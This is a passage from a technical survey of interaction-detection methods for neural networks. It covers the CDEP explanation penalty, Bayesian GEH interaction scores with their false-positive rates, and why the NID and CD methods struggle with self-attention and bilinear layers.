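Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used CD to change what a network learns. Their method, *contextual decomposition explanation penalization* (CDEP), adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the CD score of the feature group $S$ in example $i$, converted to the scale of probabilities, and $t_{i,S}$ is the score the user wants. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because CD computes its scores in a forward pass, training doesn't need the second derivatives that a penalty on gradients requires. This saves memory and lets users retrain only the last layers of a large network.

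The main example was skin cancer. In a public collection of 21,654 images, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancers did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically and penalised the network for giving them any score other than zero. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that were correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave 0.59, so most of the improvement did not require CDEP.

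In another experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour during training and inverted the colours for the test. A single pixel reveals colour, but shape depends on interactions between pixels, so they penalised the CD scores of single pixels and left groups alone. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Guessing would give 10%, and two gradient-based methods did no better than that. One possible reason the improvement was only partial is that CD includes part of an interaction in the scores of single features. It gives each feature of the AND unit a score of ½ even though neither has any effect alone, so a penalty on single pixels also discourages some of the interactions that it should leave untouched.

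Later comparisons by other groups gave mixed results. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, added misleading grey squares to the corners of training images. CDEP raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1% on handwritten digits. On pictures of clothes, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%, while an older penalty on gradients reached 89.4%. None of the six methods tested, including CDEP, improved accuracy on skin images. Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of each explanation fell on the patches in the skin images, and the result depended on the explanation method. With CDEP, this share dropped from 35.2% to 5.4% according to Grad-CAM but rose from 63.6% to 67.4% according to LIME.

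*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) made the digit task harder by placing the misleading signal on either side of the digit at random. CDEP reached 14.5% accuracy on this task, compared with 15.1% for ordinary training. On skin images, it raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 72.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 62.2%. Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP may have done worse than in the earlier work because they used a smaller network and, unlike Rieger and colleagues, did not pre-train it on ImageNet. They also argue that penalising explanations of the training examples cannot guarantee that a network ignores a feature on other inputs, unless other constraints keep its output from changing sharply between examples. Their method changes the irrelevant pixels during training and penalises wrong predictions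 on the altered images. Combined with a penalty on gradients, it reached 96.9% on the harder digit task.

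## Interactions in Bayesian neural networks (2019 to 2020)

NID and CD compute their scores from one trained network. Training on a different sample of data would change the scores, and neither method indicates by how much. This matters most to scientists who look for interactions to learn about the world. A geneticist, for example, must decide which gene pairs justify a follow-up study, but a ranked list doesn't show how many of the top pairs are likely to be false. *A new method for exploring gene–gene and gene–environment interactions in GWAS*, which scores interactions with Shapley values, ends by calling for ways to assess the uncertainty of those values.

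Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the uncertainty in interaction strength by training a Bayesian neural network and measuring the interaction in many networks sampled from it. Their measure, *Bayesian Group Expected Hessian* (GEH), gives each pair of features a distribution of strengths instead of a single number.

### Bayesian Group Expected Hessian

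The distribution over weights that a Bayesian network learns from data is called the *posterior*. Cui and colleagues approximate it with dropout. During training, each unit learns its own probability of being switched off. Afterwards, switching units off at random with these probabilities produces one draw. The full model adds a linear regression for the main effects:

$$\hat{y} = \beta^\top x + g^W(x)$$

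Here $g^W$ is the network with weights $W$. The regression lets a smaller network learn the interactions, because main effects usually dominate in real data.

For each draw, the method computes the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of $g^W$ with respect to pairs of inputs. For a product $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$, the entry for the pair is $\beta_{12}$ everywhere. Main effects, even curved ones, contribute nothing to this entry, whereas NID can falsely detect an interaction when a main effect is curved. For most other functions, the entry varies with the inputs, so a global score has to combine its values at many data points.

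Averaging the values can cancel a real interaction that is positive in one region and negative in another. Averaging their absolute values avoids this but also adds up noise. GEH is a compromise. It sorts the data points into $M$ groups of neighbours with *k*-means, a standard clustering method, averages within each group, and only then takes absolute values:

$$\text{GEH}_{ij}(W) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|A_m|}{\sum_k |A_k|}\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in A_m}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 g^W(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]\right|$$

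$|A_m|$ is the size of group $m$. An invented example with four data points shows the effect. Points 1 and 2 are neighbours, and so are points 3 and 4:

| | Second derivative at points 1 to 4 | One group | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting pair | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only the version with two groups detects the interaction and ignores the noise. This works if real interactions are similar at neighbouring points and noise is not.

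More groups therefore mean fewer missed interactions and more false ones. To choose $M$, Cui and colleagues increase it one step at a time and measure how much the results change:

$$\Delta_M^2 = \sum_i \big(w_M(i) - w_{M-1}(i)\big)^2\big(\pi_M(i) - \pi_{M-1}(i)\big)^2$$

Here $w_M(i)$ is the strength of pair $i$ with $M$ groups and $\pi_M(i)$ is its rank. A pair that keeps its rank adds nothing to the sum. They plot $\Delta_M^2$ and stop where it has nearly reached zero.

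### From draws to a decision

The method computes GEH for many draws and takes the mean and standard deviation for each pair. A pair counts as significant if its 95% interval, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, does not contain zero.

Because GEH is never negative, this rule can classify pure noise as a significant interaction. Suppose two features do not interact, and the average second derivative in each group varies between draws around zero with standard deviation $s$. If this average is normally distributed, its absolute value has a mean of $0.80s$ and a standard deviation of $0.60s$. With one group, the interval correctly includes zero. With $M$ equal groups that vary independently, the mean stays at $0.80s$ but the standard deviation falls to $0.60s/\sqrt{M}$, so the interval excludes zero once there are three or more groups. This calculation is not in the paper. The problem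 is less severe in a real network, where the groups share the same weights and so do not vary independently.

Cui and colleagues measured the false positive rate on three public datasets. They shuffled the target values 500 times, which destroys every real relationship, and counted how often an interval still excluded zero. The rate should be about 5%.

| Dataset | One group | Chosen number of groups | Each point its own group |
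|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Hourly bike rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

With the chosen number of groups, two of the three rates are close to 5%, and the third, for house prices, is nearly twice that. The rates rise with the number of groups, as the calculation predicts.

### The guarantee

Predictions are easier to check on real data than interactions, so Cui and colleagues prove two properties that connect interactions to predictions. They assume that the true function and the learned one are Lipschitz, meaning that neither can change faster than some fixed rate.

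- The total error in GEH over all pairs is at most a constant times the prediction error.
- Making the network's predictive uncertainty better calibrated can make the uncertainty of GEH as well calibrated as desired. An interval is well calibrated if, for instance, 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

They contrast this with NID, for which a more accurate network does not guarantee more accurate interactions. For example, a network with the cancelling units described earlier can represent $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly, and NID can still assign the pair a positive strength.

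A simple case shows where a bound like the first one can come from. Suppose the data fill a rectangle evenly. The average of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle equals the two-feature test at its four corners, divided by the rectangle's area. If every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the average is wrong by at most $4\varepsilon$ divided by the area.

In the same case, the bound weakens as groups get smaller, because the area shrinks, and it can fail completely at single points. For example, adding the ripple $\varepsilon\sin(x_1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\sin(x_2/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ changes predictions by at most $\varepsilon$, but it changes the second derivative by as much as 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Accurate predictions therefore limit the error in averages over large groups much more than in averages over small ones.

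In their 2021 survey, Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that GEH guarantees the connection that NID only assumes. But they question whether current approximations can train a Bayesian network accurately enough for the guarantee to be useful.

### Simulated data and the comparison with NID

The main simulation had eight features and seven interacting pairs, with linear main effects and noise. The interactions included a product, a ratio, a maximum and $\log(x_6^2 + x_7^2)$. Cui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 20,000 data points, then gradually reduced the noise to see when each method ranked the true pairs first.

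GEH with 11 groups needed less signal on average than NID, a lasso with all the products, or a Shapley-based interaction score. It needed almost as little as a regression that used the correct formulas. The Shapley-based score did well on most pairs but failed on two, including the simple product $x_1x_2$.

Cui and colleagues ran NID on the mean network of the trained Bayesian network, because NID was designed for networks with fixed weights. As of 2026, this appears to be the only published test of NID or CD on a Bayesian network. The comparison was fair in that NID and the method it was compared with examined the same trained model. But the simulation used only one formula, compared with ten in NID's original tests, and NID's accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained.

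The simulation also confirmed the need for groups. With one group, the method missed $x_2^2e^{x_3}$ because its second derivative, $2x_2e^{x_3}$, averaged about zero, as $x_2$ was equally often positive and negative. With every point in its own group, the method did not reject any false pair. With 11 groups, the 95% intervals contained almost all the true strengths.

### Real data

Cui and colleagues next added one artificial interaction at a time to the real datasets, using products, powers and ratios of two features. Even with a single group, GEH ranked the added pair best or joint best on house prices and bike rentals. On the energy data, the Shapley-based score and the lasso did better. That dataset has only about 600 points, too few to train a good neural network.

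They also analysed the original data. These are the three strongest pairs for house prices and the strongest pair for each of the other datasets:

| Dataset | Pair | Mean GEH | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | total rooms, population | 1.532 | 0.030 to 3.034 |
| House prices | longitude, latitude | 0.901 | 0.241 to 1.561 |
| House prices | total rooms, income | 0.531 | 0.065 to 0.997 |
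| Bike rentals | working day, hour | 0.337 | 0.253 to 0.421 |
| Energy use | roof area, wall area | 1.223 | 0.689 to 1.757 |

In the house price data, the interaction between total rooms and population ranks first, but its interval almost reaches zero. The interaction between longitude and latitude ranks second and is weaker but more certain. NID had ranked it first on similar data.

The method can also measure interactions between hidden units. Cui and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise one combination of two handwritten digits, such as a 7 followed by a 0. They applied GEH to units in one of the last layers and looked for the single digits that activated each unit most. The strongest interaction was between a unit for "7 on the left" and a unit for "0 on the right". NID could not analyse this network directly because it works only on fully connected networks.

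### Testing significance without a Bayesian network

The same research group later used a different approach in genetics. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network with one hidden unit for each gene. They measured interactions between these units with Shapley-based scores and assessed significance with permutation tests.

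They found that shuffling the target values, as in the earlier work, gives badly misleading results for neural networks. Shuffling removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so the network learns something quite different from what it learned on the real data. In simulations, this test marked most false interactions as significant. Their alternative keeps the main effects, shuffles only the part of the target values that the main effects don't explain, and retrains the network. This produced about the right number of false positives.

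The finding weakens part of the evidence for GEH. The false positive rates in the table above apply to data with no relationships, and may understate the rate for data with strong main effects. The separate linear regression in the GEH model may reduce the problem, but it cannot absorb nonlinear main effects.

On data from 424,389 people in the UK Biobank, the new test found 19 candidate interactions between genes that affect cholesterol. Nine of them reappeared in a Finnish dataset of 4,620 people. However, the interactions were weak, and a standard method that represents each gene by its single most predictive variant generally had more power on the UK data. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend using the network alongside that method.

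### What the 2020 remark says

In reviewing earlier methods, Janizek and colleagues wrote that the approach of Cui and colleagues "requires the use of Bayesian Neural Networks". In the same paragraph, they objected that NID does not work on networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention, and that CD is hard to apply to self-attention. They did not say that NID or CD cannot be used on Bayesian networks.

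The remark is also a little too strong about GEH. GEH needs only second derivatives, so it can score interactions in any single network with smooth activation functions, although it doesn't provide intervals unless the network is Bayesian. Janizek and colleagues themselves tested the Hessian at the input on ordinary networks.

Their other, more serious objection is that GEH examines the function only at the data points. In their XOR network, all the data points lie where the function is flat, so the second derivatives are zero and GEH cannot detect the interaction. GEH fails for the same reason on ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

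### NID with uncertain weights

NID can be run on a Bayesian feed-forward network, but combining the results is difficult. The rest of this discussion of NID and CD is inferred from how the methods work, since nobody appears to have published such experiments beyond the one trial on a mean network.

Averaging the weights across draws and then applying NID once can miss an interaction, because different weights can represent the same function. For example, $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ equals $-\tanh(-x_1 - x_2)$. If half the draws use the first form and half use the second, every weight averages to zero. NID then gives the pair a strength of 0, although it would give the pair a strength of 1 in every individual draw.

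Averaging can also create false interactions. Suppose one hidden unit combines features 1 and 2 and another combines features 3 and 4, with all weights equal to 1. In half the draws, the two units swap roles. Each unit's average weight is then ½ for each of the four features, and NID gives the pair {1, 3} a strength of 1, the same as the true pair {1, 2}.

How often this happens depends on how the posterior is approximated. With dropout, every draw switches off parts of the same set of weights, so no weights change sign and no units swap roles. The comparison by Cui and colleagues therefore avoids both problems. Many other approximations also stay close to one arrangement of the weights. An approximation can treat one set of weights as likely and another as unlikely even though both give the same function, as teaching material from the Technical University of Denmark illustrates.

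The other option is to apply NID to every draw and average the strengths. Tsang and colleagues defined the strength at a unit as its influence on the output times the smaller of the pair's two incoming weights, in absolute value. This is never negative, so random weights always add to it. Take two independent weights, $a$ and $b$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The absolute values add up to $1.596\sigma$ on average. The larger one equals $(|a+b| + |a-b|)/2$, which averages $1.128\sigma$. The smaller one therefore averages

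$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(|a|,|b|)\big] = \frac{2(\sqrt{2}-1)}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \approx 0.47\sigma$$

NID adds this up over all units. With 100 units, each with an influence of 1, and $\sigma = 0.1$, every pair gets a strength of about 4.7 even if the weights contain no information. A real interaction through one unit with two weights of 1 raises a pair's total only to about 5.6.

The real pair still ranks first if all the features have the same $\sigma$. But if two other features have $\sigma = 0.15$, their pair gets about 7.0 from noise alone. A rare gene variant is likely to have such uncertain weights, because few people in the data carry it. Averaged NID could therefore rank pairs highest because the data contain little information about them. Checking whether the interval excludes zero wouldn't help, for the same reason as with GEH and many groups.

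NID is right in one sense, since each draw does combine the two features a little. But the effect is positive in some draws and negative in others, and NID's strengths have no sign, so they can't cancel when averaged. The two-feature test only adds and subtracts outputs, so its average over draws equals the test applied to the average output, and random effects cancel.

The spread of NID's strengths between draws is also hard to interpret. Janizek and colleagues point out that two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers, so NID can score their interactions differently. A wide spread may mean that the interaction is uncertain, or only that the draws implement it in different ways.

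### CD with uncertain weights

CD is easier to use on a Bayesian network, because it works on the activations for one input and its scores have a sign. It can run unchanged on each draw of the weights. With dropout, the phrase part and the remainder only need to use the same pattern of switched-off units.

Researchers have done this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) applies it to many draws, reports percentiles of each input's score, and notes that the same procedure works with any existing explanation method. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) likewise treats the explanation of a prediction as a distribution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), a study of ocean currents, gives the rule that an input's score is more trustworthy if it has the same sign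 in every draw.

CD's interaction scores should be calculated within each draw by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole. These three scores may rise and fall together across draws, so their difference can be much more stable than any of them.

In each draw, the CD scores for the phrase and the remainder add up to the logit, so their averages add up to the average logit. But a Bayesian classifier usually averages probabilities, not logits, so this sum is slightly different from the logit of the predicted probability.

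A more important limitation is that the spread includes only uncertainty about the weights, not errors in CD itself. For example, CD misses the interaction in the AND unit, and would miss it in every draw where both features push the unit in the same direction. If all the draws are like this, every score is zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude from the narrow interval that the features certainly do not interact.

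### Bayesian networks that make interactions explicit

Making a network Bayesian can also change which interactions it learns. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied networks in which each weight has its own independent normal distribution. They measured interactions by extending the two-feature test to larger groups of features. Interactions among many features were weaker than in ordinary networks. The paper's theoretical explanation is that uncertain weights act much like noise in the inputs and early layers, and interactions among more features are more sensitive to such noise. The analysis does not cover dropout networks like those of Cui and colleagues.

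A newer approach avoids having to extract interactions from the weights afterwards. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, built a network called Bayesian-TPNN in which each hidden unit receives an explicit set of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\,\phi(x \mid S_k)$$

The set $S_k$ lists the features that unit $k$ may use, and the posterior covers the sets, the number of units and the weights. Each function $\phi$ averages to zero over any one of its features, so a main effect cannot be counted as part of an interaction. The method explores possible networks by randomly adding, removing and changing units. Some steps copy a unit's feature set and add one feature, which helps the method find larger interactions without testing every group of features.

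Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate of each main effect and interaction approaches the true one as the data grow. On three simulated datasets with 50 features, the AUC for finding interacting pairs was between 0.92 and 1.00. Triples were harder to find, with AUCs of 0.74, 0.97 and 0.66. The search also needs a good initial estimate of which features matter, which they took from another trained model. Like Tsang's Neural Interaction Transparency, Bayesian-TPNN has to be trained from scratch and cannot explain an existing network.

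## Why self-attention resists both methods (2020)

Janizek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that NID cannot be used on networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention. They were more cautious about CD, which to their knowledge "is not straightforward to apply" to self-attention layers. They repeated both claims in the 2021 journal version. Neither version gives reasons, but they can be derived from how NID and CD work.

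### The attention weights change with every input

NID starts from a matrix with one column per feature, so each column belongs to the same feature for every input. Self-attention also has stored matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. But the layer uses the same three matrices at every position, so none has a column for the third word or the fifth. The layer mixes information between positions using attention weights, which it computes anew for each sentence.

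*TensorLens* (2026) rewrites a whole transformer, including its feed-forward layers and normalisation, as multiplication of the input by one large array that itself depends on the input. If the array is held fixed, the output is a sum of one contribution per word, with no interactions. Interactions come from how the array changes when a word changes, which the array for a single sentence doesn't show.

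Different query and key matrices can also produce the same attention weights. These weights depend only on the products of queries and keys, so multiplying the query matrix by ten and dividing the key matrix by ten leaves them unchanged. NID handles this kind of rescaling in a ReLU network by multiplying a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. But the query matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, not just rescaled, if the key matrix is changed to compensate. This can greatly change the absolute values of individual entries, which NID uses, without changing the function.

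### Every word reaches every unit

Proposition 2, which NID relies on, still holds for a transformer. The proof assumes only that the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, however those units combine their inputs. So if some words interact, at least one of those units must receive all of them.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so after one layer the vector at each position depends on every word in the sentence. In models that read from left to right, it depends only on the words up to that position, but the last position, where these models make their prediction, still depends on all of them. The proposition therefore can't rule out any interaction. Tsang and colleagues got around the same problem in ordinary networks by ranking groups by the size of the weights. But an attention weight that is tiny in one sentence can be large in the next, so there is no fixed size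 to rank by.

All the words may really interact. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output, a one-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model, in which each word has a score and the output is the sum of the scores. Their proof uses a sentence that repeats one word. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector however many copies there are. "Good" and "good good good" therefore get the same output, whereas an additive model would add the word's score three times for the second. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each word, but Leemann and colleagues report that their experiments on practical models agree with it.

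This result depends on comparing sentences of different lengths. Suppose an attention layer gives equal weight to everything it reads, which happens when all queries are zero. It reads a start marker with value 0 and two words with values 2 and 4. The outputs depend on how one removes a word:

| How a word is removed | Neither word | First only | Second only | Both | Two-feature test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
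| Deleted from the sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Replaced by a stand-in with value 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

If absent words are deleted, each word reduces the other's share of attention, so the two interact. If a stand-in replaces them instead, the length stays the same and the layer is additive. NID needs no baseline, which is an advantage in a feed-forward network. But in this layer, whether the words interact depends on the baseline, and a single ranking based on the weights could not give both answers.

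Leemann and colleagues conclude that one score per word is not enough to describe a transformer. They propose a simpler model with two scores per word, one for the word's effect by itself and one for its weight when other words are present.

### Multiplication without an activation function

NID's use of the smallest weight assumes that interactions arise when an activation function acts on a weighted sum. Self-attention multiplies queries by keys before it applies any such function. If each word is a single number and the learned weights are 1, the score between two words is $x_1x_2$. The two-feature test on this score gives 1, even before the layer applies the softmax. The layer then multiplies the attention weights by the values, which creates further interactions.

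NID's rule fails for products in both directions. Take the product of two weighted sums:

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2)$$

The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in the product of the two sums is $w_1v_2 + w_2v_1$. If the first sum is just $x_1$ and the second just $x_2$, the coefficient is 1, but the smallest weight in each sum is 0, so NID would find no interaction. If the sums are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, all the weights have size 1 and NID would find a strong interaction, but the product is $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which has no interaction between the features.

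LSTMs raise the same difficulty. *Gated networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015) defines a gated network as one that multiplies the outputs of at least two neurons, a definition that covers both LSTMs and self-attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) shows that recurrent networks with linear recurrent layers and multiplicative gates can exactly reproduce self-attention without the softmax, and that such networks learned this construction when trained on simple tasks.

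### No bound from the weights alone

NID measures a hidden unit's influence with a product of weights, which is an upper bound on how much the output can change when the unit changes. The smallest such bound is called the Lipschitz constant.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that fully connected and convolutional networks share a bound of this kind, the product of the sizes of their weight matrices. They then prove that standard self-attention has no bound at all if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case, each of $N$ positions holds one number and the value weight is 1. When position $i$ holds zero, all its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every position and its output is the plain average. The derivative of that output with respect to $x_i$ is

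$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $a$ is the product of the query and key weights, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the numbers. A small change in $x_i$ shifts attention towards the numbers at one end of the range, which affects the output more when the numbers are further apart. With two positions holding 0 and 2 and $a = 1$, the derivative is 1.5. Changing the 2 to 20 raises the derivative to 100.5 with the same weights. No number computed from the weights alone can therefore take the place of NID's influence measure.

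Kim and colleagues point out that a bound does exist if the inputs are limited in size. This case is realistic because layer normalisation, which often comes just before attention, keeps attention's inputs within a fixed range. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that depends on the weights and the largest allowed input, and grows with the square root of the sequence length. On real text in the transformers BERT and GPT-2, the measured value grew only with the fourth root, though it did grow with the square root on inputs constructed to be difficult. But a bound for a whole layer can't be used to rank pairs of words, because it doesn't distinguish one pair from another.

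Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that does have a bound for inputs of any size. It computes scores from the distance between queries and keys and uses the same matrix to produce both. Like the networks that Tsang designed to be readable, it has to be trained from scratch.

### Where the claim about NID is too strong

For convolutions, "unusable" goes too far. A convolution is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so one can write it out as an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Liu and colleagues did this for their own weight-based method. Max-pooling is no obstacle either, because a few ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers exactly:

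$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$$

NID would run on the resulting network, but its ranking would be of little use. With a 28 by 28 pixel image and a 3 by 3 grid of weights, each first-layer unit receives 9 of the 784 pixels. Only about 3% of pixel pairs share a unit, and NID would give every other pair a strength of zero even if later layers combine them. This happens because NID looks for interactions only at the first hidden layer, not because the network has convolutions.

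Simple recurrent networks without gates are a similar case. For sentences of a fixed length, one can unroll them into a feed-forward network with one layer per word. But the second word then enters at the second layer, so the first layer never combines two words. LSTMs can be unrolled too, but the result still contains multiplications by the gates, which NID has no rule for.

NID could handle the small feed-forward network in each transformer layer, which has fixed weights and processes every position separately. Many models use the GELU in this network, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Its slope reaches about 1.13, slightly more than NID's bound allows, but multiplying the bound by 1.13 fixes this without changing the ranking. NID would then rank pairs of numbers inside one position's vector, not pairs of words.

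*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for interactions at this place in GPT-2 Small. It splits the input to one layer's GELU into contributions from separate components, then measures how far the joint effect of two components differs from the sum of their separate effects. This applies the two-feature test inside the network. Because the method uses activations as well as weights, it doesn't need a ranking that holds for every input.

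The claim about NID is therefore correct for self-attention between words if it means reading the transformer's own weights, but it does not rule out applying NID to a feed-forward surrogate.

### Five operations without a CD rule

CD can work without fixed weights, but it needs a splitting rule for each operation. By 2019 it had rules for weighted sums, the activation functions and gates of an LSTM, ReLUs and max-pooling. Transformers also add a layer's input to its output, which CD can split easily by adding the two parts separately. They use five other operations for which CD had no rule.

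**The query-key product.** If the query and the key each have two parts, their product has four terms:

$$(\beta_q + \gamma_q)\cdot(\beta_k + \gamma_k) = \beta_q\cdot\beta_k + \beta_q\cdot\gamma_k + \gamma_q\cdot\beta_k + \gamma_q\cdot\gamma_k$$

Computing the terms is easy, and CD already expands the gates of an LSTM in this way. The obstacle is that the two middle terms combine the phrase with its context, so they can be assigned in more than one way. The original CD would put both in the remainder, but Jumelet and colleagues had already shown that another assignment can be more useful.

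Both of CD's approaches to activation functions can be extended to softmax, but they give different results. Suppose a position has two attention scores, both 1, so each attention weight is ½. The phrase contributes the first score and the context contributes the second, so the phrase's scores alone are (1, 0). One approach, taken from the ReLU rule, computes the softmax of these scores and assigns the rest to the remainder. The other averages over the two orders in which the phrase and the context can be added, as CD does for the LSTM.

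| Rule | Phrase part of the two weights | Remainder | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the phrase's scores alone | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.23, 0.23 | 0, 0 |
| Average over orders | 0.23, −0.23 | −0.23, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The difference comes from the weights softmax gives when all scores are zero. Janizek and colleagues note that CD turns features off by setting them to 0. But a score of 0 doesn't turn a position off in a softmax, because $e^0 = 1$ and the position still receives a share of the attention. If all $n$ positions score 0, each share is $1/n$, and nothing in the network determines whether that share belongs to the phrase. An exact average over orders is easy to compute for two parts, but if each of 20 words is a separate contributor, it needs the softmax for more than a million subsets.

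Multiplying attention weights by values is much like multiplying an LSTM's gate by its candidate content. Suppose "good" has a value of 0.8 and would get an attention weight of 0.5, but "not" lowers the weight to 0.1. CD can expand the product, which gives "good" 0.4 and the interaction −0.32, the same numbers as in the LSTM example. It can also leave the attention weights whole, as it does with the output gate, which gives "good" 0.08 and the interaction zero. Both splits take little computation and add up to the correct output. Leaving the weights whole is simpler, but it hides every interaction in which one word changes how much attention another receives.

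**Layer normalisation.** Subtracting the mean is easy, because the mean of β + γ is the sum of their means. Dividing by the spread is difficult because the spread depends on both parts, so again there is no unique way to split the result. Let the phrase's part be β = (0.1, −0.1) and the remainder be γ = (3, −3). Their sum is (3.1, −3.1), which normalises to (1, −1). Dividing both parts by the true spread, 3.1, gives the phrase about (0.03, −0.03). Normalising β alone gives (1, −1), which credits the phrase with the whole output. The first split looks more sensible here, but it ignores the context's effect on the scale.

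The **GELU** is the easiest of the five. It acts on one number at a time and gives 0 for an input of 0, so both ReLU rules work unchanged. The two rules still disagree, as they did for the ReLU. If the phrase contributes 2 and the context −3, the output is −0.16. Singh and colleagues' rule gives the phrase 1.95, while averaging over orders gives it 0.90.

If each operation has just two reasonable splits, a single transformer layer allows 32 versions of CD, and the parts add up to the right output in all of them. "Not straightforward" is therefore a fair description of applying CD to self-attention. CD can work there, unlike NID, but someone has to choose the rules for splitting each operation, and later extensions include such rules.

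### Bilinear layers

Another option is to change the network so that its weights do show the interactions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace the feed-forward part of a transformer with *bilinear layers*. Each hidden unit in such a layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs and applies no activation function:

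$$g_a(x) = (w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{ai}v_{aj} + w_{aj}v_{ai})$$

The numbers $b_{ij}$ form the unit's *interaction matrix*. For two different features that are each 0 or 1, the two-feature test gives exactly $2b_{ij}$, whatever values the other features take. The layer's outputs are weighted sums of the units, so their interaction matrices are the same weighted sums of the units' matrices.

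Because the entries keep their signs, interactions that cancel in the function also cancel in the matrix. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2$ equals $2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, which is additive. The two units' entries for the pair are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. NID would add their absolute values and detect an interaction.

A large matrix is still hard to read, so Pearce and colleagues break it into eigenvectors, which are patterns of input weights. The output is then a sum of squares:

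$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i\cdot x)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is a pattern and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is its weight. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. The two squares cancel if only one feature is present, and only the first remains if both are. A pair of patterns with opposite eigenvalues can therefore work like an AND. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), introduced this way of analysing bilinear layers and found that adding noise during training made the patterns easier to interpret.

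On handwritten digits, the strongest patterns resembled pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network had to label a digit "true" if it resembled a hidden target image or that image's negative. Earlier analysts had worked out the rule for a conventional network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its strongest pattern showed the target directly, though their method does not work on the original network.

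They also found a mechanism for negation in a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. They first trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe activations as combinations of a few recognisable signals. One output signal became active at words such as "not" and made positive words more likely to come next. In its interaction matrix, signals for negative sentiment had strong positive interactions with signals for negation but almost none with themselves, so both kinds had to be present for it to activate. Two of the matrix's eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the AND arrangement described above. An approximation using only these two components correlated with the signal's real activation at 0.66.

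Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. A broader test on three transformers supports it. For most output signals, two patterns were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the signal was active. But the signals came from autoencoders trained on data, so the analysis depended on data as well as the weights.

Bilinear layers did as well as the gated layers common in current language models at equal training time, and slightly worse with equal data. Their main limitation for this purpose is that they replace only the feed-forward part, so the interactions they show are between numbers or signals within one position's vector. Words still combine through softmax attention.

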